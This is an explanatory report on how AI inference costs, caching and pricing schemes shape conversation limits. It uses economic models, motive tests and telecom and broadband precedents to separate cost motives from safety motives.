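# How inference costs and pricing shape deployed AI models and their safety measures

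## What a conversation costs and who pays for it

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on specialised chips in data centres, and every reply takes up some of their time. Engineers call the work of producing replies inference, to distinguish it from the earlier work of training the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the price of the inference they provide. They also decide how long a conversation may run, when a model may end one, which model answers a request and who gets access to the strongest models. They give safety as the reason for many of these limits. For example, a long conversation may draw a vulnerable user deeper into a delusion, and a capable model may help an attacker break into computers. Many of the same limits also save computing or bring in revenue, so outsiders have trouble telling why a company set them. How much that matters depends first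 on how much money an ordinary conversation involves.

### Tokens and memory

A model handles text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and providers measure use in tokens. To answer a message, the model first reads the input, which is all the text it has to respond to. The chips can process the input tokens side by side because the whole text is available from the start. The model then writes the output one token at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each, because each token depends on the ones before it. Writing therefore uses the chips for longer than reading does, and providers charge more for it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prompt caching* lists current prices, and output costs five times as much as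 input for every model on the list.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The tokens in this reasoning count as output, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how many the model may use.

The model retains nothing between messages, so the chat application resends the whole conversation with each new one, and the model has to process all of it again before it can answer. The third request, for example, contains the first two messages, the replies to them and the third message. Most applications also put a system prompt at the top, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see.

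Long text also takes up memory. As the model processes a token, each of its layers (the successive stages of the calculation) produces numbers that the model needs again for every later token. The chip holds these numbers in fast memory while the model writes, and they take up more space as the text grows. A hypothetical model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number, needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or about 8 gigabytes for a conversation of 25,000 tokens. A high-end AI chip has between 80 and a few hundred gigabytes, and the model fills much of that. A few long conversations can therefore use as much memory as many short ones.

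A chip's calculating speed is a poor guide to how many users it can serve, because memory matters too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, includes a November 2026 index that compares inference chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by speed. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, which is consistent with long prompts needing more memory. Anthropic's larger current models have no listed surcharge for long prompts, so customers do not pay for memory consistently.

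### Fifty turns at once, or five at a time

Suppose that each user message has u tokens and each reply has a tokens, and call one message with its reply a turn. On turn k the model reads k user messages and k − 1 earlier replies, which makes u·k + a·(k − 1) tokens. Adding this up over n turns gives:

Input tokens = u·n(n + 1)/2 + a·n(n − 1)/2

Output tokens = a·n

Total output grows in proportion to the number of turns, but total input grows roughly with the square of that number, so a conversation twice as long has about four times as much input to process.

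With messages of 100 tokens and replies of 400, a fifty-turn conversation uses 617,500 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At Fable 5's launch prices, the input costs about $6.18 and the output $1.00, or about $7.18 in total. Splitting the same fifty exchanges into ten conversations of five turns each, the limit Microsoft set for its Bing chatbot in February 2023, reduces the input to 55,000 tokens and the total cost to $1.55, with the output unchanged. The single long conversation costs 4.6 times as much for the same number of replies.

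The late turns account for most of this. The first turn costs about 2 cents and the fiftieth about 27. By the ninth turn, the customer has paid more in total for input tokens than for output tokens. A system prompt of s tokens adds s·n input tokens under both arrangements, so it doesn't change the gap between them.

When the provider stores what the model has already processed, a company that pays for its users' conversations has much less reason to keep them short than these figures alone would imply.

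### What caching does to the bill

Prompt caching stores the processed form of earlier text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. For Fable 5, Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens for text read from the cache, a tenth of the normal input price. With caching, the fifty-turn conversation costs about $1.66 and the ten short ones $1.10, ignoring the separate charge for writing to the cache. The difference falls from $5.63 to 56 cents, because it comes entirely from rereading earlier text.

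Later models have narrowed the gap further. Axios reported in September that Fable 5.1 kept the base prices and cut the price of rereading processed text by 75% (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In November, Fable 5.2 lowered the base prices by a fifth (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its prices per million tokens are $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for rereading cached text (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The table applies the formula to both sets of prices, again without the charge for writing to the cache.

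| | One 50-turn conversation | Ten 5-turn conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June 2026), no caching | $7.18 | $1.55 | $5.63 |
| Fable 5, earlier text from cache | $1.66 | $1.10 | $0.56 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026), no caching | $5.74 | $1.24 | $4.50 |
| Fable 5.2, earlier text from cache | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.11 |

Caching therefore removes most of the saving from keeping sessions short. At current prices, splitting a fifty-turn conversation into shorter sessions would save a provider about 11 cents, and nearly all of the remaining cost would come from generating the replies.

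Real bills are somewhat higher. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to the cache, which brings the Fable 5 figures to about $1.90 and $1.30. Cached text also expires after five minutes without use. If a customer's application caches everything but the customer takes six minutes over each message, they would pay the writing charge on the entire conversation at every turn. Fifty turns would cost about $8.72, more than without caching. Developers can extend this limit to an hour by paying twice the input price for cache writes, which would reduce the cost of the same conversation to about $2.08.

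Some changes in the middle of a conversation also make the stored text useless. In the documentation for its coding tool, Anthropic warns that changing the effort level on most models forces the system to recompute the entire request. Switching models normally has the same effect, but Anthropic waives most of the resulting charge when its own safety checks cause the switch, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

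The formula leaves out the cost of explaining the problem again, which a user who starts a new session often has to do. Suppose each of the nine restarts in the example begins with a pasted summary. At Fable 5's prices, with caching, a summary of about 4,500 tokens wipes out the 56-cent saving. At Fable 5.2's prices, about 1,400 tokens (roughly a thousand words) is enough.

Anthropic's measurements are consistent with the arithmetic. *Prompt caching with Claude*, from the time of the Claude 3.5 models, reports that a ten-turn conversation with a long system prompt cost 53% less with caching. The formula gives 47% for ten turns with no system prompt. The same page reports a 90% saving for questions about a 100,000-token book, where the stored text is much longer than everything else.

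### Prices, marginal costs and opportunity costs

The figures above are prices, and nobody can infer from them what Anthropic spends to serve the conversation. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or far above cost when it has no close rival. The 75% cut in the price of cached rereading may reflect cheaper storage, or it may be meant to attract customers who run long automated tasks. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price per token. Customers who pay the higher price get a larger share of the chips for the same number of tokens.

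For an AI provider, the marginal cost of a reply is the cost of producing one more, and the opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same computing power. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay from a newsletter on the technology business, argues that only opportunity cost matters much in AI. The essay compares an AI provider with a factory. A factory owner pays for land and machines whether or not the factory makes another widget, and will keep producing as long as the price covers raw materials and other costs that vary with output. An AI provider has no raw materials. It has already paid for its chips, and their electricity costs a fraction of what the chips do, so it will run them all the time and only has to decide what to run on them.

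The essay's example is Microsoft, which missed investors' expectations for growth at Azure, its cloud business, despite strong demand. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explained that Microsoft had first allotted chips to its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to research, and that Azure received the remainder. Hood said Azure's growth figure would have been above 40 if it had received all the chips that came online over two quarters. The chips cost Microsoft the same either way, but using them for its own products and research meant giving up cloud revenue.

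The analyst Doug O'Laughlin, whom the essay quotes, argued in January 2025 that marginal costs were back because reasoning models use more computing for each answer. The two positions differ mainly in the period they consider. In any given week the number of chips is fixed, so one more conversation on an idle chip costs little beyond electricity. Over two years, a company whose users hold longer conversations has to contract for more chips, and the cost of those conversations includes the extra chips.

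These contracts are large. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that, according to the filing Anthropic made before its planned sale of shares, the company has committed to billions of dollars of computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for idle chips, so shortening conversations would save it almost nothing.

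Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. During such a shortage, a long conversation uses capacity that another customer would have used. If that customer would have paid the list price, the list price is a fair estimate of the conversation's opportunity cost to the provider, but a poor estimate of what the provider spends on it.

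### Who pays

Whether a provider gains from a shorter conversation also depends on how it earns its money.

Under metered pricing, the customer pays for each token, so a limit on length reduces the provider's revenue unless its chips are fully used and another customer takes the freed capacity. In that case, revenue stays about the same, because the new customer pays about what the old one would have.

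Under a flat-rate plan, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee, usually for a limited amount of use. When conversations are shorter, the provider keeps all of the saving because the fee doesn't change. At Fable 5's launch prices, a hypothetical $20-a-month plan would cover about twelve fifty-turn conversations with caching and fewer than three without it.

Free service brings in no direct revenue, so the provider bears the whole cost in the hope that some users will later pay. With advertising, the provider can earn revenue from free users, and longer conversations give it more chances to show ads. Stratechery argues that Meta is in an unusual position because it already has a large advertising business and no cloud customers waiting for the same chips, so it gives up little other revenue by serving ordinary consumers. OpenAI's very large consumer audience, in contrast, competes for computing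 with business customers who pay more.

A company that is short of chips may treat flat-rate and metered customers differently, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. Metered customers had full access from the first day. Subscribers could use the model at no extra charge for about two weeks, after which they would have to buy credits to use it. Anthropic said it would extend that period "if capacity allows". Both groups had the same model and safeguards, so the difference in treatment came from capacity and how each group paid.

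### How quickly inference is getting cheaper

A cost that matters this year may not matter next year, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarised Epoch AI's estimate of the decline, which is based on the lowest price of reaching a given score at successive dates on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Just under eighteen months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

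The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, and the underlying cost of computing fell more slowly than the price. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the 13-fold trend from 2023.

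Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and the earlier estimates it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to measure price changes in three ways. The price of any one model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The quality-adjusted estimate is fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data shifted it by a large fraction of the measured decline.

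Zhu's figure for completed tasks is the closest of these to the cost of a conversation. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, but companies with popular chatbots tend to move their users to newer models that write more before they answer. A provider could cut its costs sharply by offering last year's quality, but its customers would notice. Fable's base price fell by only a fifth between June and November 2026, while Epoch AI's trend implies a fall of nearly two thirds for constant performance over the same period. Companies will therefore probably have a financial reason to limit use for as long as they keep spending their savings on more capable models.

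### When cost and safety lead to the same decision

Confounding occurs when two possible causes predict the same observation, so the observation alone does not show which was at work. Cost and safety can be confounded in this way as explanations for a company's decision. For example, a company might limit a free chatbot to five turns because it worries about what happens in long conversations, or because it wants to save on chips.

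Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 prompted an argument of this kind. Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the model's skill at finding security flaws. Stratechery accepted that this danger might be real, and noted that Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and had a commercial reason to keep competitors from copying the model. Any one of these reasons would lead a company to sell to a small group of customers who pay well.

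People who suspect a cost motive often call the company's stated reason a pretext, which is only one possibility. One way to distinguish the possibilities is to ask what the company would have done without one of the two reasons.

| | Would it adopt the measure if this saved no money? | Would it adopt the measure if this made nobody safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | No | Yes |
| Safety measure that happens to save money | Yes | No |
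| Mixed motive, either reason enough | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed motive, both reasons needed | No | No |

Safety is a pretext when a company acts to save money and cites safety because it sounds better. If the company would have acted even without the saving, the saving is a coincidence. Mixed motives are probably common in large organisations, where one team proposes a limit because of harm to users and another agrees to it because it frees up chips. Safety and cost can also settle different parts of one decision. Concern about harm might lead a company to limit the length of conversations, while the cost of computing leads it to choose ten turns when thirty would have been safe enough.

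These categories don't determine whether the measure works. A company that shortens conversations purely to save money may still protect some users, and a limit adopted in good faith may protect nobody. Motive is more useful for predicting what the company will do later. A company that limited conversations because chips were scarce has reason to lift the limit when chips become plentiful, even if the danger remains, and to keep it during a shortage, even if the danger has passed.

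## What pricing theory predicts, and how to tell a cost motive from a safety motive

How a company charges determines which limits would make it money, which helps predict when it will tighten or lift them. Economists worked out what most pricing schemes reward long before chatbots existed, and since 2025 several groups have applied this theory to AI models.

### Flat rates

Many AI companies sell monthly subscriptions. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, surveyed the pricing pages of companies on a Forbes list of leading AI firms and found public prices for 29 products. Sixteen were sold as flat subscriptions with a usage quota, the most common arrangement.

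Because a flat fee doesn't rise with use, a few heavy users can wipe out the profit from everyone else. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month. Ninety of them use $5 of computing each, and the other ten use $200 each. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $2,450. If it limits everyone to $100 of computing, the light users are unaffected, spending falls to $1,450, and a loss of $450 becomes a profit of $550. The provider could raise the fee to $25 instead, but some light users would then leave, and the average cost of serving the remaining customers would go up.

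Health insurers have the same problem with patients who need a lot of care. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) compares the two kinds of contract. Under many American health plans, patients pay part of their bills up to a yearly maximum and the insurer pays everything after that. A capped AI plan reverses this, with the provider covering use up to the cap and the customer paying for anything beyond it. The paper predicts that subscribers will rush to use up their allowance before it resets, and that use will also jump just after the reset. If so, the limits cause some of the surges in demand that providers have to manage. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on public data.

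A provider that charges a flat fee also has an incentive to make replies cheaper by using a smaller model, shortening answers or reducing reasoning effort. Customers find these changes harder to notice than a message limit.

### Metering

With metered pricing, the provider profits from every extra token as long as the price is above the cost, so it has a reason to make replies longer, including the parts the customer never sees.

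In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) measured this incentive with open models on 106 programming tasks. Their system wrote one or eight candidate answers to each task, checked them, and delivered the first that passed. A metered customer would pay for every candidate. When the system handled one task at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the customer's bill by about eight but the computing cost by only 1.3 to 2, because the chip could generate the candidates in parallel.

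Feng and Stiller then put the measurements into a model in which an AI company and the cloud company that runs its software split the revenue equally. For one AI model, metering led the companies to choose eight candidates, while a fixed fee with the same average charge led them to choose one. In one run, the eight candidates produced 19 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones across the 106 tasks. Metering was better overall if customers valued a correct answer highly enough to outweigh the extra errors, waiting and computing; otherwise, the fixed fee was better.

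Competition does not necessarily fix this. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers that each charge 25% more than their costs, and a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or 90% at a cost of $1. After paying, the customer is $1.09 better off with the cheaper setting and 55 cents better off with the expensive one. The second provider's best offer leaves the customer only 38 cents better off, so the customer stays with the first provider whichever setting it uses. That provider earns 6 cents on the cheaper setting and 25 cents on the expensive one, so it chooses the expensive one. This choice gains the provider 19 cents and loses the customer 54. In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and general questions, the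 market was up to 19% inefficient by a standard measure that compares it with the best possible outcome.

A dishonest provider can also raise the bill without doing any extra work. Many words can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the customer cannot see which split the model used. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider bills for four. Making providers publish how likely the model was to produce each token would expose implausible splits. Even then, the paper found that a simple program could overcharge by up to 11.2% for one small Llama model, or up to 0.28% under a stricter standard of plausibility. The paper proves that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge by the character remove the incentive to misreport.

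Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for a different practice, in which the provider secretly makes the model write more. Their audit sends the same question twice, the second time with an added instruction that encourages a long answer. If the provider has already lengthened the replies, the instruction adds much less length than it normally would. Seven of the 15 commercial services they tested showed this pattern. However, they count any undisclosed lengthening, even if the provider believes longer answers are better, so the audit can't show why a provider lengthened its replies.

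Customers can sometimes choose the reasoning effort themselves, which limits the provider's control over it. In the model in *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026), the provider's default changes the amount of reasoning only when users value the convenience of keeping it. Many users of consumer chatbots probably value that convenience.

### Advertising

An ad-funded provider profits from longer conversations if the ads bring in more than the replies cost. A safety limit on conversation length would then lose it money, whereas the same limit saves money under a flat fee.

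Too many ads can drive users away. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that a provider should show an ad only when the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free reply, which includes the chance that the user stays and later subscribes. Competition makes ad-free replies more attractive for the provider because users can switch to a rival.

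Companies can also give users higher usage limits in exchange for seeing ads. When OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT in February 2026, users could avoid them by upgrading to a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day (Ji, Xu and Feng, *Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). A message is no more dangerous without an ad beside it, so the two message limits must differ for financial reasons. By the end of August, OpenAI reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

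### Busy hours and speed tiers

A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some are mostly idle at night. Economists first studied this problem for electricity, where power stations have to meet the evening peak. According to the theory of peak-load pricing, customers at busy times should pay for the capacity, and everyone else should pay only the running cost. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI services, where each accepted request slows down the others, so the ideal price would account for the delay it causes.

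In practice, AI prices rarely change with the hour. In Gupta's survey, only products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had an off-peak discount. A provider with constant prices can still ration use during busy hours through limits, as some AI plans do.

Providers can also charge for speed. A chip that works on many requests together produces more tokens in total, but each customer waits longer. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, modelled a seller that cannot tell which customers are in a hurry, so it offers a fast tier and a slow one and lets them choose. In simulations based on two generations of Nvidia chips, two tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were high relative to what customers would pay. The slow tier in this model is cheaper to run. A provider could also deliberately slow down requests in the cheaper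 tier while chips are idle, which would save nothing but might persuade more people to pay for speed.

### Damaged goods

Economists use the term "damaged good" for a product that its maker has deliberately made worse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) argues that manufacturers do this to charge different customers different prices, and that it can leave everyone at least as well off. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of a DVD player that Sharp sold in two versions, one of which it had made worse by hiding a control.

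A chatbot with a message cap can work in the same way. Suppose 100 professionals value unlimited use at $200 a month and a capped version at $40, while 100 casual users value them at $50 and $30. Assume computing is free. If the company sells only unlimited use, it earns the most by charging $200, which only the professionals will pay, for revenue of $20,000 a month. If it adds a capped plan at $30, it has to lower the unlimited price to $190 so that the professionals don't switch, but the casual users now buy too, and revenue rises to $22,000. The professionals save $10 each and nobody is worse off. The company therefore has a good reason to impose the cap even though it neither lowers computing costs nor makes anyone safer.

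This works because the professionals mind the cap far more than the casual users. McAfee proved that a damaged version is unprofitable when it gives every customer the same proportion of the full product's value. If everyone in the example valued the capped plan at half as much as unlimited use, the company would earn only $15,000 from selling both. A message cap mostly affects people who use the service heavily, so it separates customers fairly well. A refusal to discuss making weapons affects very few customers of either kind, so it would be a poor way to sell upgrades.

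*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) recommends that a seller with limited capacity give every customer the same model and use caps, rolling time windows and delivery speed to separate impatient customers from patient ones. If the seller put a weaker model on the cheaper plans, it would lose revenue that it could keep by using caps.

The same reasoning can lead a company to turn customers away. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) derives the most profitable set of plans for a monopolist that knows the range of its customers' needs but not what each customer would pay. Each plan combines an upfront fee with a price per token, and customers who value the service most pay a larger fee and a lower price per token. In one worked example, the seller serves no one whose valuation is below a third of the maximum, which excludes 56% of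 potential customers. The excluded customers would all have paid more than the cost of serving them, but a plan cheap enough for them would have tempted better-paying customers to switch. A revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), has customers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at cost, and matches these budgets to plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in plans with some advertising. A company that offers these plans alongside an ad-free plan makes the ones with ads worse than it would if it sold only subscriptions. Ad-free subscribers then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

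Price discrimination, charging different customers different prices for much the same product, is therefore a third possible reason for a limit, besides cost and safety.

### A model of a cap

A small model shows why a cap alone does not reveal the reason for it. Suppose a provider chooses L, the maximum number of turns in a conversation, to make the following as large as possible:

V(L) − c·K(L) − h·H(L)

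V is revenue, K is the computing that conversations use and H is expected harm. The weight c is what a unit of computing is worth to the provider, which during a shortage means its opportunity cost. The weight h is how much the provider cares about harm. It includes concern for users and fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, so a company interested only in profit can still have a high h.

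Assume that each extra turn brings in less revenue than the one before, and adds at least as much computing and harm. The best cap is then the point at which one more turn would bring in exactly as much as it costs. Writing V′ for the change in V from one more turn, and likewise for K and H:

V′(L) = c·K′(L) + h·H′(L)

If c or h goes up, the last turn now costs more than it brings in, so the provider lowers the cap. Differentiating the equation gives the size of the effect:

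dL/dc = K′ / (V″ − c·K″ − h·H″)

dL/dh = H′ / (V″ − c·K″ − h·H″)

Longer conversations use more computing and risk more harm, so K′ and H′ are positive. The shared denominator is negative under the assumptions above. A rise in either weight therefore reduces L. Feng and Stiller proved a related result for a provider choosing from a fixed list of computing budgets. If computing gets cheaper, and the saving is at least as large for bigger budgets, the provider chooses the same budget or a larger one.

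An outsider who sees only the cap has one equation and two unknowns, so many combinations of c and h fit equally well. For example, let V(L) = 12L − 0.1L² and K(L) = H(L) = L², in arbitrary units. The best cap is then 6 / (0.1 + c + h). The table shows three companies that all choose a cap of 20 turns.

| | c | h | Cap now | Cap if c halves | Cap if h halves | Cap if both halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
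| Cares only about cost | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Cares only about safety | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Cares about both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 30 |

The companies behave differently when one weight changes and the other stays the same. When both fall together, they look identical again.

Price discrimination affects V. In the example, revenue peaks at 60 turns, so a company that ignored computing costs and harm would set the cap there. If the company also sells a plan with longer conversations, a generous free cap removes a reason to upgrade, and revenue might peak at 20 turns instead. The company would then choose the same cap as the other three, even though its c and h are both zero.

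### Six motive tests

A motive test is an observation we would expect to differ depending on whether a company is motivated by cost or by safety. The model and the pricing theory suggest six such tests, most of which also help identify a company that wants to sell upgrades.

| Observation | Cost | Safety | Selling upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving becomes cheaper | Limit loosens | No change | Little change |
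| Customer offers to pay more | Limit lifts | Limit stays | Limit lifts |
| Chips are busy | Limit tightens | No change | No change |
| What sets off the limit | Amount of use | Content or signs of harm | Amount of use |
| Customer pays by the token | No limit, unless chips are short | Limit applies | No limit |
| Effect on the company's income after computing costs | Rises | Falls | Rises |

The main weakness of the price test is that c and h often fall together. A new model may be both cheaper to run and safer in long conversations, which gives every company a reason to raise its cap, whatever its motive. Falling token prices can also be misleading, because demand may grow faster than the supply of chips. The opportunity cost then rises, and a company that cares only about cost tightens its limits while its advertised prices fall. The best evidence comes from occasions when only one thing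 changes, such as when a new data centre opens but the model stays the same, or when a worrying safety finding emerges but capacity doesn't change.

A company that exempts paying customers from a limit may be motivated by money, safety, or both. The exemption can suggest a mainly financial motive, because paying $200 a month doesn't make a dangerous sixtieth turn of a conversation safer for the user. But there are also safety reasons to exempt people who pay. Their billing details make them easier to identify, and the company can ban them more effectively and be more confident that they are adults. A business customer may also sign a contract that makes it responsible for supervising its own users. Exemptions for people who prove their identity but pay nothing would support the safety explanation, while exemptions for anyone with an anonymous prepaid card would support the financial one.

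A limit that tightens on weekday afternoons and loosens overnight almost certainly follows the load on the chips. If anything, a company worried about vulnerable users might be stricter late at night, when they may be tired and alone. The test is harder to apply to a worldwide service, since night in one country is the working day in another. Human safety reviewers may also fall behind at busy times, which would give a company a safety reason to tighten limits then. A constant limit is weak evidence of motive, because many companies prefer simple rules. A monthly allowance, like a broadband data cap, counts use the same at any hour.

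The unit in which a company measures use can also hint at its motive. Computing costs depend on tokens, so a token limit that gives cached tokens less weight tracks those costs closely. A limit on turns tracks them poorly, because one turn may contain ten words or ten thousand. Rules triggered by content, such as a user describing plans for self-harm, have an obvious safety purpose. However, a company might also limit turns or tokens for safety if its model's safeguards weaken over a long conversation, and a content rule can save money if it sends flagged requests to a cheaper model.

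Metered customers provide a cleaner comparison, at least when chips are plentiful. If a customer pays a price p for each unit of computing, revenue is p·K(L), and the provider's objective becomes:

(p − c)·K(L) − h·H(L)

As long as p is higher than c, longer conversations earn the provider more money, so only concern about harm gives it a reason to cap them. A limit that also applies to metered use is therefore good evidence of a safety motive, with two exceptions. During a shortage, c can rise to p or above it, and every model has a maximum amount of text it can handle at once, which limits conversation length for technical reasons.

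The lack of a limit on metered use is weaker evidence of a cost motive. Metered customers are mostly developers, who can add limits suited to their own products. A consumer chatbot is more likely to have users who are teenagers or in distress, so a company could reasonably protect them more.

A company that gives up income to keep a limit in place probably has some reason besides money. This is the hardest of the six tests to apply, because outsiders rarely know what the company would have earned without the limit. Stratechery's argument about opportunity cost makes it harder still. Suppose a company that is short of chips turns away $10 million of business and sells the same computing capacity to others for $9.5 million. The restriction costs it only $500,000, not $10 million. A company may also accept a loss now because it expects a reputation for caution to attract business customers later.

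### Combining the tests

Each test has a loophole or a result that could have an innocent explanation, so an outsider will usually need several tests. Additional tests help less if they share the same weakness.

Suppose an outsider thinks cost and safety are equally likely to explain a limit, and that a company would exempt paying subscribers 80% of the time if its motive were cost and 40% of the time if it were safety. Finding such an exemption raises the probability of a cost motive from 50% to 67%. Finding that the company also exempts metered customers should raise it only a little more, because a company that trusts customers whose billing details it holds will probably exempt both groups. Applying the same percentages again would give 80%, but that wrongly treats the two exemptions as independent.

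Evidence that the limit also loosens overnight for free users would add much more support for a cost motive, because the company knows no more about those users at night than during the day.

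## What telephone, broadband and cloud pricing showed

Telephone and broadband companies limited their customers' use long before chatbots existed, and they often said that congestion made the limits necessary. Regulators and researchers could sometimes check that claim against records of when the limits applied and to whom. Cloud companies have more often blamed abuse. Many of these limits exist because customers prefer flat prices, which don't discourage heavy use.

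### Why customers like flat rates

American telephone companies used to offer many households a choice between flat-rate local service and measured service, which had a lower monthly fee but charged for calls. In *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987) modelled a household's choice of plan together with the number, length, time of day and destination of its calls. They have to be modelled together because a household that expects to call a lot will choose the flat rate, and then has no reason to call less. They found that raising the charge for calls brought in almost no extra revenue, because enough households switched to the flat rate.

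Customers show flat-rate bias when they choose a flat rate even though paying per unit would have cost less for the same use. *The Psychology of Two-Part Tariffs* cites research on this bias as evidence that people prefer flat fees to per-unit charges. In *Paying too much and being happy about it*, Lambrecht and Skiera (2006) studied the bias with four analyses of three data sets, one of which covered more than 6 million internet connections. They also studied the opposite mistake, in which customers choose to pay per unit when a flat rate would have cost less.

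Paying more for a flat rate can be rational. For example, a customer who would owe $12, $9 and $31 over three months on a meter would pay $8 more in total at a flat $20 a month, but would never get a $31 bill. People may also enjoy a service less when they can watch the charge going up, as in a taxi. In Lambrecht and Skiera's data, customers were much more likely to leave if their plan was too small for them, but not if it was too big.

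The preference for flat rates has limits. When optional tariffs became available in one local telephone market, households soon switched to the cheapest one, even though they could save only $5 on average. Still, Schuster and Spann (2024) note that several studies have documented flat-rate bias, so a company that moves its customers to metered pricing risks losing them. Many broadband companies kept flat rates and capped usage by their heaviest users, as AI companies have done since.

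### Comcast and file sharing

In 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest broadband provider in the United States, noticed that BitTorrent had stopped working properly. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from each other's computers. Comcast at first denied blocking or slowing anything. After the Associated Press ran tests and found that Comcast was interfering, the company said it did so only when the network was busy.

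The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, describes how Comcast's equipment sent forged messages to both computers in an upload. Each message appeared to be an instruction from the other computer to end the connection. One customer tested his line at different hours and on different days. Whatever the time, about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads failed, as did all his uploads with another file-sharing program. Comcast then admitted that it interfered regardless of congestion or the time of day.

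The FCC assumed for the sake of argument that easing congestion was an important goal, but found that Comcast's practice fitted that goal poorly. Comcast interfered with people who used little capacity if they ran a program it targeted, and it did so at quiet hours and probably in neighbourhoods without congestion. People using other programs were unaffected, even if they used huge amounts of capacity at busy times. Comcast could instead have charged the heaviest users extra, slowed them down whatever they were doing, or worked with the makers of the software.

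Comcast's stated reason for interfering with BitTorrent fit poorly with what it did, which casts doubt on that reason but doesn't establish the real one. Comcast may have wanted to protect its video sales. The FCC noted that people could use BitTorrent to watch video they might otherwise have bought from Comcast, whose pay-per-view revenue grew 22% in 2007. Or Comcast may simply have picked a crude tool that was easy to install.

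There was a technical case for singling out file sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes New Government Constraints on Internet* (2008), a law firm's criticism of the order, argues that file-sharing programs evade the internet's standard congestion controls, which date from 1987, by opening many connections at once. The controls divide a crowded line roughly equally between connections, so a program with twenty connections can take far more than a program with one. That would justify slowing these programs only when the line is crowded.

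The FCC voted three to two against Comcast. Comcast responded that its practice was limited management to avoid congestion that harms consumers, and that it had already set itself the same deadline for ending the practice. It switched to a system that ignored which program a customer was using, and in October 2008 it introduced a cap of 250 gigabytes a month. An appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the FCC had not shown that it had the legal authority to issue it. The court did not decide whether the interference was reasonable.

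### Data caps without congestion

By 2014, monthly data limits were common. *Broadband Internet* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that all four of the largest mobile providers and seven of the 13 largest home broadband providers charged customers extra, slowed their connections or otherwise treated them differently according to how much data they used.

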